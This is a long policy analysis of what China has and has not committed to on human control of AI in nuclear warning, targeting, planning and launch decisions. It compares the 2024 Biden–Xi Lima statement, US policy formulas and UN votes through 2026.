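# China's silence on AI in nuclear warning, targeting and planning

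## The work that precedes a nuclear launch decision, and where AI can enter it

China is one of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. In November 2024 its president, Xi Jinping, and the US president, Joe Biden, affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before political leaders make this launch decision, the state must collect intelligence, watch for incoming missiles, track its own forces, choose targets and draft the plans from which leaders pick. Artificial intelligence can be used in each of these tasks, but China has made no known public commitment about its use in any of them.

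Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and passes orders to its forces. The American system combines equipment from several decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the rule that governs all of them as "always/never". The forces must always be able to carry out a genuine presidential order, and a weapon must never go off without one. These requirements are in tension because every lock that stops an unauthorised launch could also fail and block an authorised one.

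Intelligence, early warning, force management, targeting and option generation precede a nuclear launch decision. These tasks give leaders the information and options they need to decide, but they do not authorise anything. Much of the software used for them is decision support, which sorts, predicts or recommends but does not authorise action.

### One retaliation, from first signal to order

The steps leading to a nuclear launch decision are much better documented for the United States than for China. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) works through a hypothetical Russian first strike on the United States, and most of its steps would have some counterpart in any state that plans to retaliate. The uses of AI at each step are plausible but unconfirmed.

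Intelligence work starts well before any missile is launched. In Hays's scenario, agencies report that Russia has dispersed its mobile missiles and moved forward aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. An image-recognition model could search satellite pictures for those missiles, and a language model could condense the day's reports. If the image model misses camouflaged launchers, or the language model drops an analyst's "probably", the president's advisers begin the crisis with a false picture and no sign of the error. Drawing on his time as a US Air Force general, Shanahan (2025) worries in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders may not know AI played any part, because the software is in an ordinary intelligence system that nobody thinks of as nuclear.

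Early warning means detecting the attack itself. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a launch within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missiles in mid-flight. To guard against false alarms, American practice requires agreement between two independent sources that work on different physical principles, a rule called "dual phenomenology". Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect AI to merge such feeds and help tell real warheads from decoys. A commander who used to see two readings, one of them doubtful, might then see only a single figure for the likelihood of attack. And if one model interprets both the infrared and the radar data, a flaw in that model can corrupt both, so the two sources are no longer independent.

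Hays thinks that well-designed AI could also make warning data clearer, giving more people time to consult for longer. Time is short because an intercontinental attack may leave 15 to 30 minutes, and a submarine-launched one only a few. False alarms also happened before machine learning. In 1979 a training tape produced a false warning at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command. Officers convened a threat assessment conference, and the matter went no further.

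Force management means tracking, dispersing, alerting and maintaining nuclear units and weapons. Saltini and colleagues note that the United States already automates reports on the readiness of its forces. A more ambitious tool would forecast how many missiles, bombers and submarines will still be usable in half an hour. Leaders would see only the forecast, and waiting would look reckless to them if it showed most of the silos gone in twenty minutes but sensible if it showed the submarines surviving. A small modelling assumption about the enemy's accuracy could change which view a leader takes.

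Targeting matches weapons to places. Planners keep databases of fixed sites and use reconnaissance to find mobile targets. AI could re-rank the target list by threat, importance and current position as new intelligence arrives. But many military systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, a condition specialists call entanglement. A command post might move up the list because it directs conventional air raids, and the display might not show a leader that destroying it would also cut off the other side's nuclear commanders.

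The next step is option generation, which means producing and ranking the strike plans that leaders choose from. The United States keeps a library of plans written in peacetime and supplements it with "adaptive planning", which tailors responses to the crisis at hand. Saltini and colleagues describe a model in which AI tools continuously generate, evaluate and reprioritise options. Software used this way could determine which options leaders know about.

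Leaders decide in a series of secure conferences, first whether the warning is real, then how to respond. A US president who decides to strike proves his identity with codes from a card and selects an option. Software could simulate the consequences of each option on request, but its estimates of deaths or enemy missiles destroyed might look more precise than the underlying guesses justify. Shanahan warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, which he expects to be worst under stress and time pressure.

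Last, the order goes out. In the American system, officers turn it into short encrypted messages and send them by several routes at once, including very-low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. AI could route messages around damaged links. Transmission comes after the launch decision, but information also flows back to leaders. A program that infers from partial acknowledgements which units have received the order would influence whether leaders think they need to resend it or can still call it off.

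These steps feed one another, so an error in one spreads to others. A misread heat signature can change the ranking of targets and then the plans, even when every later program works as designed. Shanahan calls these chains cascading effects and doubts that any current simulation can capture how the whole enterprise would behave in a real crisis.

### China's arrangements

Under its no-first-use policy, China pledges never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or under any circumstances. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, finds the pledge repeated in two government white papers from 2025. The pledge affects the sequence above because a state that only strikes second can in principle wait for explosions on its own soil, rather than base its decision on a few minutes of radar data. It does need second-strike capability, the ability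 to retaliate after a nuclear attack. It might also prefer an early-warning counterstrike, which means launching after it detects an attack but before the missiles land. Whether that would keep the pledge depends on whether "first use" means the enemy's launch or the first detonation.

The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body, has authority over the weapons. The Washington Times (2024) reported that a US Air Force think tank had concluded that only the commission, chaired by Xi, has the authority to order a launch. Saalman, citing research for the same think tank, writes that orders in a nuclear campaign would most likely go straight from the commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that direct conventional operations. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of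 China*, the commission wrote its preference for tight central control into regulations in 1967, and Chinese leaders have since put strict control ahead of the missile force's survivability where the two conflicted.

Three Chinese services have nuclear weapons. The navy has missile submarines. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) reports that on 6 July China tested what was probably a JL-2 submarine missile, which flew more than 7,200 kilometres. The air force has the H-6N bomber. The Rocket Force operates the land-based missiles. It began as a purely nuclear service but now fires conventional missiles as well, and it grew from 22 launch brigades in 2005 to 41, according to the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Chinese Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*.

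The DF-26, an intermediate-range missile, can carry conventional or nuclear warheads. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimates that China has 300 launchers for it but only 100 nuclear warheads. Software that the Rocket Force bought to track and disperse its conventional DF-26 units could therefore end up managing nuclear forces without anyone having decided that it should. Saltini and colleagues describe China's nuclear command, control and communications system as much simpler than the American or Russian systems and free of Cold War hardware, which makes new technology quicker to install. China's sensors and software are poorly documented.

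### A thousand plans and a free choice

In this invented case, a country has suffered a nuclear strike on one of its bases. Its planning software receives 1,000 possible responses, all of which the surviving forces could carry out. The software scores them, discards 997 and shows the leader the remaining three. The leader reads all three, questions the generals and picks one without pressure from anyone. An officer sends the order.

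A human did make the decision, because the leader could have picked another plan or refused all three. Nobody could fairly accuse the government of breaking a promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Most of the narrowing, though, happened before the leader looked at the screen. From a list of 1,000 plans, the software chose one of 166,167,000 possible sets of three. Singling out one plan among 1,000 takes about ten yes-or-no questions. Cutting the list to three is equivalent to answering roughly 8.4 of them, and the leader's choice is equivalent to answering the other 1.6. This arithmetic doesn't measure how important each choice is. The leader still decided whether to fire at all, which may matter more than everything else put together.

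Suppose, however, that the scoring rule rewards plans by the share of enemy launchers they destroy in the first hour. A plan to wait a day scores zero, as does a plan to hit a single remote airfield as a warning, so both end up among the 997 rejected plans. The three that remain are all large and fast, and a leader who picks the smallest may believe he has shown restraint.

One reply is that staff officers have always sorted war plans for leaders, and that no leader has ever read a thousand of them. That seems right to me, though incomplete. The example doesn't justify banning such software, which might sort plans better than exhausted officers do.

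If the leader asks why waiting is not on the list of options, a colonel who dropped it can account for that choice, but there may be nobody in the room who can do so if it was dropped by a scoring model that learned its weights from data.

The principle that a human decides leaves all of the following to the state's discretion:

- who sets the scoring rule, and whether any political leader approves it
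- what data the software relies on, and how anyone tests it
- whether an officer must review the discarded plans, or can call them back
- whether the screen must always include the option of waiting
- whether the leader learns that software did the sorting

A government could keep its promise whether it answered these questions carefully or not at all. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research group, makes the same point about China, writing that AI can enter NC3 anywhere from the processing of warning data to targeting while people stay in the decision. No international rule covers these uses of AI. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists no agreed definitions, constraints or guidelines on AI tools in nuclear operations.

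### Principles, task commitments and disclosures

A general principle, such as the 2024 Biden–Xi statement, covers the launch decision or human control in general without mentioning the warning, targeting and planning work that comes before the decision. How much the statement covers depends on what "human control" means, and China has not publicly defined the phrase in any detail.

In a task commitment, a government accepts a limit on how AI is used in a specific part of that work. It might promise, for example, that no AI output will ever count as one of the two independent confirmations of an attack, or that officers will review every plan its software rejects. The American formula is between a principle and a task commitment. It keeps a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decision, so it covers some of the earlier work, but it doesn't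 specify any tasks or define which actions are critical.

A disclosure describes what a state has or does. The United States publishes the names of its warning satellites and radars, and its budget office estimates that sustaining and modernising NC3 will cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. Even so, outsiders cannot tell how much AI is in the system. In July 2025, Saltini and colleagues judged that advanced AI was very probably being integrated. They based this on official statements and on AI companies' work with the nuclear weapons laboratories. Two months later, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, though he thought it was almost certain to enter neighbouring systems. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, lists the extent of such integration as an area of growing uncertainty.

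A state can endorse a general principle, make commitments about specific tasks, or disclose its systems, and it can do any one of these without the others. For example, it can promise that an officer will check every warning without naming its radars. China has endorsed the general principle but has made no known public commitment on AI in intelligence, early warning, force management, targeting or option generation.

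## What China has said about human control, 2021 to 2026

Chinese officials have applied the phrase "human control" to three things. In papers for the United Nations, they have asked for human control over "relevant weapon systems". In November 2024, Xi and Biden applied the phrase to the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the autumn of 2026, Xi told Donald Trump that AI as a whole must stay under human control. Only the 2024 wording mentions nuclear weapons, and none of the statements mentions early warning, targeting or any other task that precedes a launch decision.

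China said even less before 2021. Saalman found that China's 2017 national AI plan mentioned nuclear matters only in a line about security at nuclear power plants.

### The 2021 position paper and the 2023 initiative

In December 2021 China submitted a position paper to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Xinhua (2021) reported that Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament, called the paper his country's first proposal to regulate military AI. The central demand in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), listed under technological security, is that relevant "weapon systems must be under human control". China also wrote that states should try to ensure that people can suspend these systems at any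 time.

China did not explain which systems are relevant. It did not mention nuclear weapons either, though several of its other requests would bear on them. It asked the major powers to prevent "strategic miscalculation" and damage to the global strategic balance, which is language used in nuclear diplomacy. It asked states to regulate military AI in tiers, avoid the premature use of technologies that could have serious consequences, train operators, and treat a human as "the final subject of responsibility". A government could base limits on AI in missile warning on any of these requests, but China did not define the tiers or assign any military task to a tier.

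Foreign ministry statements in the following years said that AI should also be traceable, predictable and auditable, among other qualities. Traceability would be very useful in the planning software from the earlier example, because someone could reconstruct why the software had dropped the option of waiting. Nothing in Saalman's summary of these statements suggests that the ministry had nuclear planning in mind.

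In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China's foreign ministry asked all countries, and major ones especially, to take "a prudent and responsible attitude" to the research, development and use of military AI. The wording is broad enough to include a missile-warning radar, but each state judges for itself what is prudent and could meet the standard without placing a human in any particular role.

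China has been more specific about autonomous weapons. In 2024 talks under the conventional weapons treaty, it distinguished "unacceptable" systems, which would need a legal ban, from "acceptable" ones, for which states would take steps to reduce the risks. Chinese diplomats do write graded rules for military AI when they choose to, but no comparable Chinese scheme is known for nuclear operations.

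### What Washington wanted before Lima

The United States sought a nuclear pledge for at least a year before it got one. According to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, news reports ahead of the Biden–Xi meeting of November 2023 indicated that Washington wanted an agreement to keep autonomy out of nuclear command and control or, failing that, a formal dialogue on the subject. One newspaper, citing unnamed sources, reported in a headline that the two presidents were "set to pledge" a ban. Lawfare concluded that China would not yet commit.

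American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their governments' first formal talks on AI. On 24 June, Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security on Biden's National Security Council, spoke at a Council on Foreign Relations event in the United States. The Council's president told the audience that the discussion was on the record (*China Strategy Initiative Launch Event*, 2024).

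According to the Washington Times (2024), Chhabra told the audience that autonomous systems should not "be getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon", and that every country should sign up to this. The newspaper paraphrased him as saying that China did not agree, and wrote that at the Geneva talks Beijing had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces. Chhabra's quoted words set out only the American position, so the claim that China refused depends on one newspaper's account of what one American official said.

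Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported for Reuters, in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, that the Geneva talks "are not believed to have touched on nuclear weapons decision-making", which is hard to reconcile with the account above. The two reports could both be accurate if the Americans raised the subject and the Chinese declined to discuss it, since one participant might call that a rejection while another might say the topic never came up. The Washington Times (2024) reported in August that, according to Chinese officials, even discussing such systems with the United States would undermine nuclear deterrence, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

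Keeping machines away from a launch decision is a broader commitment than keeping a person in charge of the decision itself. The newspaper described the American aim as a commitment to keep humans in the loop for action related to nuclear command and control, which is close to the US "informing and executing" formula. If China did refuse that in May, it could have accepted the Lima sentence in November without changing its mind, because the Lima sentence committed it to less.

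### The Lima sentence

Xi and Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024, alongside an Asia-Pacific economic summit. Each government published its own summary, or readout, of the meeting. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that the leaders affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

The English version of Beijing's readout, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the same phrase, except that the presidents "stressed" the need. In Chinese, as reprinted in Nanhai Today's *习近平同美国总统拜登在利马举行会晤* (2024), the clause is 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, which literally means that the decision on the use of nuclear weapons should remain under human control.

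The verb 维持 means to maintain something that already exists, so the leaders presented human control as already in place, without describing it. The Chinese noun phrase is also slightly looser than the English one. A "decision on the use" of nuclear weapons could include how to use them and against what, as well as whether to use them. On a generous reading, it could also include the choice among strike plans, though nothing in either readout suggests that the drafters intended this.

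Neither version of the clause mentions AI. The surrounding paragraph is about AI, and both presidents' advisers plainly understood the clause that way, but its wording would apply equally to an older kind of automation. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand, or Perimeter, that could launch missiles automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders. The Washington Times reported concern that Beijing might be considering something similar, but offered no evidence of such a project. Most people would say that such a system violates the Lima sentence, but a government that had one could reply that its leaders exercised human control when they switched it on. The meaning of "human control" is therefore not fully settled, even for the launch decision.

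The two readouts differ more in the text around the nuclear clause than in the clause itself. The White House reported that the leaders also saw a need to address the risks of AI systems, to improve AI safety, and to develop military AI in "a prudent and responsible manner". Beijing's first readout, posted at 08:28 on 17 November, omits all three points. At 12:04 the same day, the Chinese Foreign Ministry posted a fuller account by its spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes all three and repeats the nuclear clause. Because the ministry published the missing points in under four hours, their initial omission looks more like editing than disagreement.

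China had never before said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that nobody had feared an imminent handover of nuclear weapons to AI in either country. He called human control over the decision a "straightforward proposition" and "a good place to start", The Edge Singapore reported. Sullivan did not claim that the two governments had settled anything about the warning, targeting and planning that come before the decision.

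### Back to "relevant weapon systems"

Five months later China responded to a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain. In its submission, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (Chinese Foreign Ministry, 2025), China cited its 2021 paper and 2023 initiative by name. It repeated that people must bear final responsibility and that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control". It did not mention Lima or nuclear weapons, and it dropped the 2021 request that people be able to suspend a system at any time.

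China's submission includes new and practical proposals to test AI by level of risk and manage it by category, so that regulators could respond quickly. China gave no examples, but software that helps decide whether a missile attack is real would presumably fall into the highest category of any such scheme.

In November 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a white paper on arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation. The council wrote that military AI should leave "the ultimate responsibility" with human beings, and that states should ensure that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions". The official English translation introduced the term "human primacy". Saalman reads the passage as a return to broader wording after the explicitly nuclear wording of the year before, and as a sign that China's posture is open to ambiguity and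 change.

"Return" may overstate the change, since China had been using the phrase since 2021 and used it in April 2025, seven months before the white paper. China (2025) also told a meeting of the conventional weapons treaty that military AI should be "people centered", again in general terms. Chinese officials seem to have used one wording with UN audiences throughout and another only once, at a meeting with an American president. The white paper passage does not withdraw what Xi agreed to in Lima.

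Saalman still has a point about the white paper. It covers arms control, restates Beijing's no-first-use pledge and discusses China's nuclear forces, so it was the natural place for China to repeat the Lima sentence as its own statement. According to Saalman, China did not do so. The known Chinese versions of the sentence all describe Xi's meeting with Biden, who left office two months after Lima.

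### Algorithms and war decisions

The defence ministry came closest to addressing decision support on 11 March 2026. A journalist asked its spokesperson, Jiang Bin, about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and that US forces had used AI tools extensively against Venezuela and Iran. His answer, reported in Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), began with the white paper's language that human primacy must prevail and that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control.

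Jiang then listed four choices that he said erode ethical restraint and accountability in war and risk "technological runaway":

- unrestricted use of AI by the military
- use of AI to violate the sovereignty of other nations
- allowing AI "to excessively affect war decisions"
- giving algorithms the power to determine life and death

The item on war decisions differs from all of China's earlier texts, which concern who controls a weapon or who takes a decision. Jiang was talking about influence on a decision that a person still takes, which is the problem in the case of the thousand plans. A nuclear decision is a war decision, so his words could apply to intelligence, warning, targeting and planning.

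Jiang's remarks still fall short of a commitment. The word "excessively" implies that some influence is acceptable, and he did not say how much. He was answering a question about the United States and criticising its conduct, and he did not describe any rule that binds the Chinese military. An answer at a press briefing also carries less weight than a State Council white paper. Even so, his remarks are a better basis than the Lima readout for holding China to a standard on nuclear decision support.

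### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Xi met Trump three times in 2026, first in Beijing in May. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout of that summit, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), does not mention AI. According to the ministry's readout of the White House talks on 24 September, published under the same title, Xi proposed further dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and added that "AI must be kept under human control". His remarks on AI were about the technology in general and did not mention weapons.

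The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two sides described it differently. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to coordinate more closely against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own remark, whereas it reports that the two sides agreed on an action plan for the overall relationship. Its account of Trump's remarks doesn't mention AI, and the report doesn't mention military operations or nuclear weapons.

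US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a stronger version on television the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Later in the interview, he said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

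These are different promises. A software assessment that a missile attack is under way could count as a military decision, in which case Bessent's first sentence would require a person to take part in early warning. His second sentence covers only the start of a major operation, such as a nuclear strike, so for nuclear weapons it would largely repeat what was said in Lima. It might even be weaker, because an officer who only relays an order is "involved" without controlling anything.

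Bessent's and Xinhua's accounts do not strictly contradict each other. Xi may have spoken broadly while the two presidents, or their staffs, also discussed military operations. But Bessent was listing the achievements of a trip his own president had just made, and an American official cannot make commitments for China. In 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry published the Lima sentence in its own name by the following morning. Xinhua's report on Shenzhen contains no statement equivalent to what Bessent described. Until Beijing publishes one, the safest description is that China has called for human control of AI in general and that the United States reports an agreement on military operations.

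### Whether "all relevant weapons systems" already covers these tasks

In 2025 China called for human control over all relevant weapons systems. A Chinese diplomat could argue that this already covers the systems that support nuclear missiles.

Armed forces sometimes count sensors, networks and software as part of a weapon. Saalman's survey of American systems includes one officially named the "NC3 weapon system", which would make nuclear command and control itself a weapon system. The Chinese white paper lists early warning and command and control among the capabilities of China's "nuclear force system". A reader who takes the two passages together could reasonably conclude that human control extends to both early warning and command and control.

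The history of the phrase suggests the opposite. China coined it for a treaty on conventional weapons. In a working paper for the same treaty, China (2022) linked "relevant weapon systems and their means of warfare" to international humanitarian law. In the 2021 paper, the phrase appears alongside requests to reduce collateral casualties and prevent indiscriminate effects. These concerns are mainly about uncontrolled weapons on a battlefield. This argument is weaker for the white paper, which covers arms control as a whole, so it can't settle the question alone.

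The diplomacy before Lima is harder to explain if the phrase had covered nuclear weapons since 2021. In November 2023, Beijing could have agreed to the sentence Washington wanted without conceding anything new, but it took another year to do so. The delay is only suggestive, because governments do hold back easy concessions to trade later.

Even if the diplomat is right and the phrase covers everything, China's statements would rule out little. In a hypothetical case, a warning model merges infrared and radar data and calculates that an attack is 96 per cent likely. The data are faulty, but the leader trusts the figure and orders a launch. Officers controlled the missiles throughout and could have halted the launch until the last moment, so the weapon systems were under human control. The leader took the decision, so the case is also consistent with the Lima sentence. Operators could have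 switched the model off at any time, which satisfies Xi's words in September and November 2026 on their most natural reading. Only Jiang's word "excessively" gives a critic grounds to object, and he did not define it.

The objection therefore justifies calling the coverage arguable. It would take a good deal more to turn the phrase into a task commitment.

### The tasks against the texts

The table below shows whether each Chinese text requires human control of AI, or at least limits AI's influence, in each of six nuclear tasks. "Explicit" means China named the task. "Arguable" means a broader phrase could include it. "Absent" means the wording does not cover it on an ordinary reading. Bessent's account has no column because it is American.

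A few cells are open to dispute. Intelligence is marked absent under "relevant weapon systems" because software that sorts satellite pictures for analysts is hard to call a weapon, even on the diplomat's reading. Option generation is marked arguable under Lima because software that removes most choices could be said to take part in the decision. The 2023 military clause is marked absent throughout because it calls for prudence rather than control.

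The entries marked absent depend on how widely anyone has looked, and one sentence about early warning in a source not covered here would change the result. The table draws on the official texts and press reports above, which run from December 2021 to 20 November 2026, and on Saalman's survey of official and secondary sources, published in February 2026. It does not draw on a separate search of Chinese ministry archives, military newspapers or diplomats' speeches for statements on AI in nuclear warning, targeting or planning. It also leaves out Ambassador Shen Jian's remarks in Geneva in June 2026 and any Chinese statement on Shenzhen after 20 November.

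| Nuclear task | "Relevant weapon systems" (2021, April 2025, November 2025) | Global AI Governance Initiative, military clause (2023) | Lima sentence (2024) | Defence ministry (March 2026) | Xi on AI in general (September and November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Absent | Absent | Absent | Arguable | Arguable |
| Early warning | Arguable | Absent | Absent | Arguable | Arguable |
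| Force management | Arguable | Absent | Absent | Arguable | Arguable |
| Targeting | Arguable | Absent | Absent | Arguable | Arguable |
| Option generation | Arguable | Absent | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
| Launch decision | Arguable | Absent | Explicit | Arguable | Arguable |

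## Broader commitments that other states have made and China has not

In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. This commitment is broader than the one Xi and Biden affirmed in Lima more than two years later, because "informing" covers work done before a leader decides. China's own statements either omit that work or only arguably cover it.

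No known Chinese text contains this wording. That sets China apart from the three Western nuclear powers, but much less from the nine nuclear-armed states as a whole. Russia and India have not adopted the wording either, and the Arms Control Association, which collected national statements up to July 2026, quotes nothing from Israel or North Korea. None of the statements it collected limits AI in a named task such as early warning.

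### The American formula beside the Lima sentence

The Biden administration made its commitment in the October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of US nuclear policy. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment".

The formula presupposes that the president, a human, makes the decision, and it covers what reaches him beforehand and what happens to his order afterwards. The Lima sentence covers the decision but omits most of the work before and after it. In the table, "covered if critical" means that a human must take part whenever the work is critical to informing or executing the president's decision.

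| Task | Lima sentence (2024) | US formula (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Absent | Covered if critical |
| Early warning | Absent | Covered if critical |
| Force management | Absent | Covered if critical |
| Targeting | Absent | Covered if critical |
| Option generation | Arguable | Covered if critical |
| Launch decision | Explicit | Assumed |
| Sending the order | Absent | Covered if critical |

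Some entries in the right-hand column are more clearly critical than others, though they look alike. Early warning is critical when a president is deciding whether to launch before enemy missiles land. Intelligence is harder to classify, because a model that sorts satellite pictures a year before a crisis may shape what the president believes when the crisis comes. A government lawyer could argue either way about whether that work was critical. In force management, a forecast of how many missiles will survive the next half-hour informs the decision, but a program that schedules engine repairs probably doesn't.

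The word "terminate" extends the American formula to decisions to stop using nuclear weapons. A president who has fired a few weapons and wants to stop needs to know which units have already fired and which are still acting on his order, and the formula requires a human in that work if it is critical. The Lima sentence is about the decision to use nuclear weapons, and its drafters may not have been thinking about stopping.

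### Where the wording came from, and whether it still stands

A US government advisory body had also proposed the narrower commitment. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". This is close to what China accepted at Lima in 2024, so the narrowness of that commitment was not simply the result of China weakening an American idea.

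Britain was the first of the three Western powers to make such a commitment, in its defence AI strategy of June 2022. It promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", however it used AI in its strategic systems, and encouraged other nuclear states to promise the same. "Political control" suggests control by ministers rather than radar operators, so this promise, too, was mainly about the decision to use nuclear weapons.

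The broader wording came two months later, in a joint American, British and French paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three governments committed to "human control and involvement", whereas the Nuclear Posture Review that autumn committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop". The joint wording seems slightly more demanding, because a person can be in the loop without controlling much.

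The US Defense Department had defined "human in the loop" in 2012, but for weapons. As the Arms Control Association explains, a human is in the loop if the system needs an operator to select specific targets and authorise attacks on them. A human "on the loop" can stop an automated action but doesn't have to approve it. This distinction works well for drones but is hard to apply to a warning computer, which doesn't attack anything. The nearest equivalent would be an officer who must confirm each warning before it goes to the president, but the American formula doesn't explicitly require that.

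Congress endorsed a narrower principle in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which made it US policy that AI should not compromise "positive human actions in execution" of the president's nuclear decisions. That wording covers the transmission of the president's orders to the forces, but not the information the president receives before deciding.

Donald Trump's administration has kept the broader formula. In May 2026, in its national report for that year's treaty review conference, it promised that a person would always have a part in "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use. It dropped the words "all actions critical to" from the older text. This could strengthen the promise, since officials can no longer exempt a task by calling it uncritical. It could also weaken it, because the older text required a human for every critical action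 and one officer somewhere in the warning chain might now be enough. The Arms Control Association treats the new sentence as a reaffirmation of the old policy, which is the natural reading unless the administration explains the edit.

France referred to the 2022 commitment in its report for the 2026 conference, under a heading on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them.

### Summit texts put to China in 2023 and 2024

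China has had several chances to sign documents on military AI, but not all of them contained the nuclear wording. In February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, it joined the Call to Action, a general appeal for responsible use that made no commitment on nuclear weapons.

The United States presented its own Political Declaration on military AI at the same summit. The first draft included the "informing and executing" sentence, which Washington removed before opening the declaration to other governments that November. More than 50 have since joined. China has not, but this is poor evidence of its position on the nuclear wording, which was no longer in the text.

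The second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, produced a non-binding Blueprint for Action that called it "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" in the actions that the three Western nuclear powers had named in 2022. About 60 governments endorsed the blueprint. The Arms Control Association lists the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan among the endorsers, but not China, Russia or India.

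Just over two months later, Xi affirmed the narrower sentence in Lima. This suggests that Beijing could accept a commitment to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not over the work that informs it. However, China may have objected to one of the Blueprint's many other provisions, since governments had to endorse or decline the whole document. The Arms Control Association reports no explanation from China for staying out.

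### The United Nations resolution of 2025

In July 2025 Mexico began consulting other governments on a draft resolution about the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* calls it the Assembly's first attempt to address these risks.

The text, UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is not legally binding. In it the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight" be maintained over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear states to do two things:

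- adopt and publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control of these systems, and ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use
- inform relevant forums about how they carry out those policies, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security

The request to put the principle into practice goes further than the American formula, because a government that complied would have to explain, at least in outline, what its officers do.

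How many tasks the resolution covers depends on what counts as part of the system. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, includes situational awareness, planning and force management, which would bring in most of the work before a launch decision. But Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) find in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that China uses the term mainly for the software and applications of technical command-and-control systems. A Chinese official could therefore accept the Assembly's wording and still think it didn't apply to a radar or an intelligence database.

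The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*). The opponents included the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea. The full Assembly then voted 118 to 9 in favour, again with 44 abstentions, and RSIS lists China, India and Pakistan among the abstainers.

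The three governments that had made the broader promise voted against the resolution. China, which had not made that promise, abstained, so a ranking of the nuclear powers by this vote alone would put China ahead of Britain.

The opponents gave different reasons for their objections. Russia's delegate called the initiative premature, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). He said that states had no common understanding of "artificial intelligence" or "human control", and that such talks should take place mainly among states with nuclear weapons, as part of a wider discussion of strategic stability. According to RSIS, the United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command and control.

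Some governments without nuclear weapons had similar doubts about the drafting. In the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Japan said it had abstained because the text needed a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text neglected the specific issues of human control over nuclear weapons. Egypt also voted in favour but, by contrast, regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition in search of agreement when the nuclear states still did not support it.

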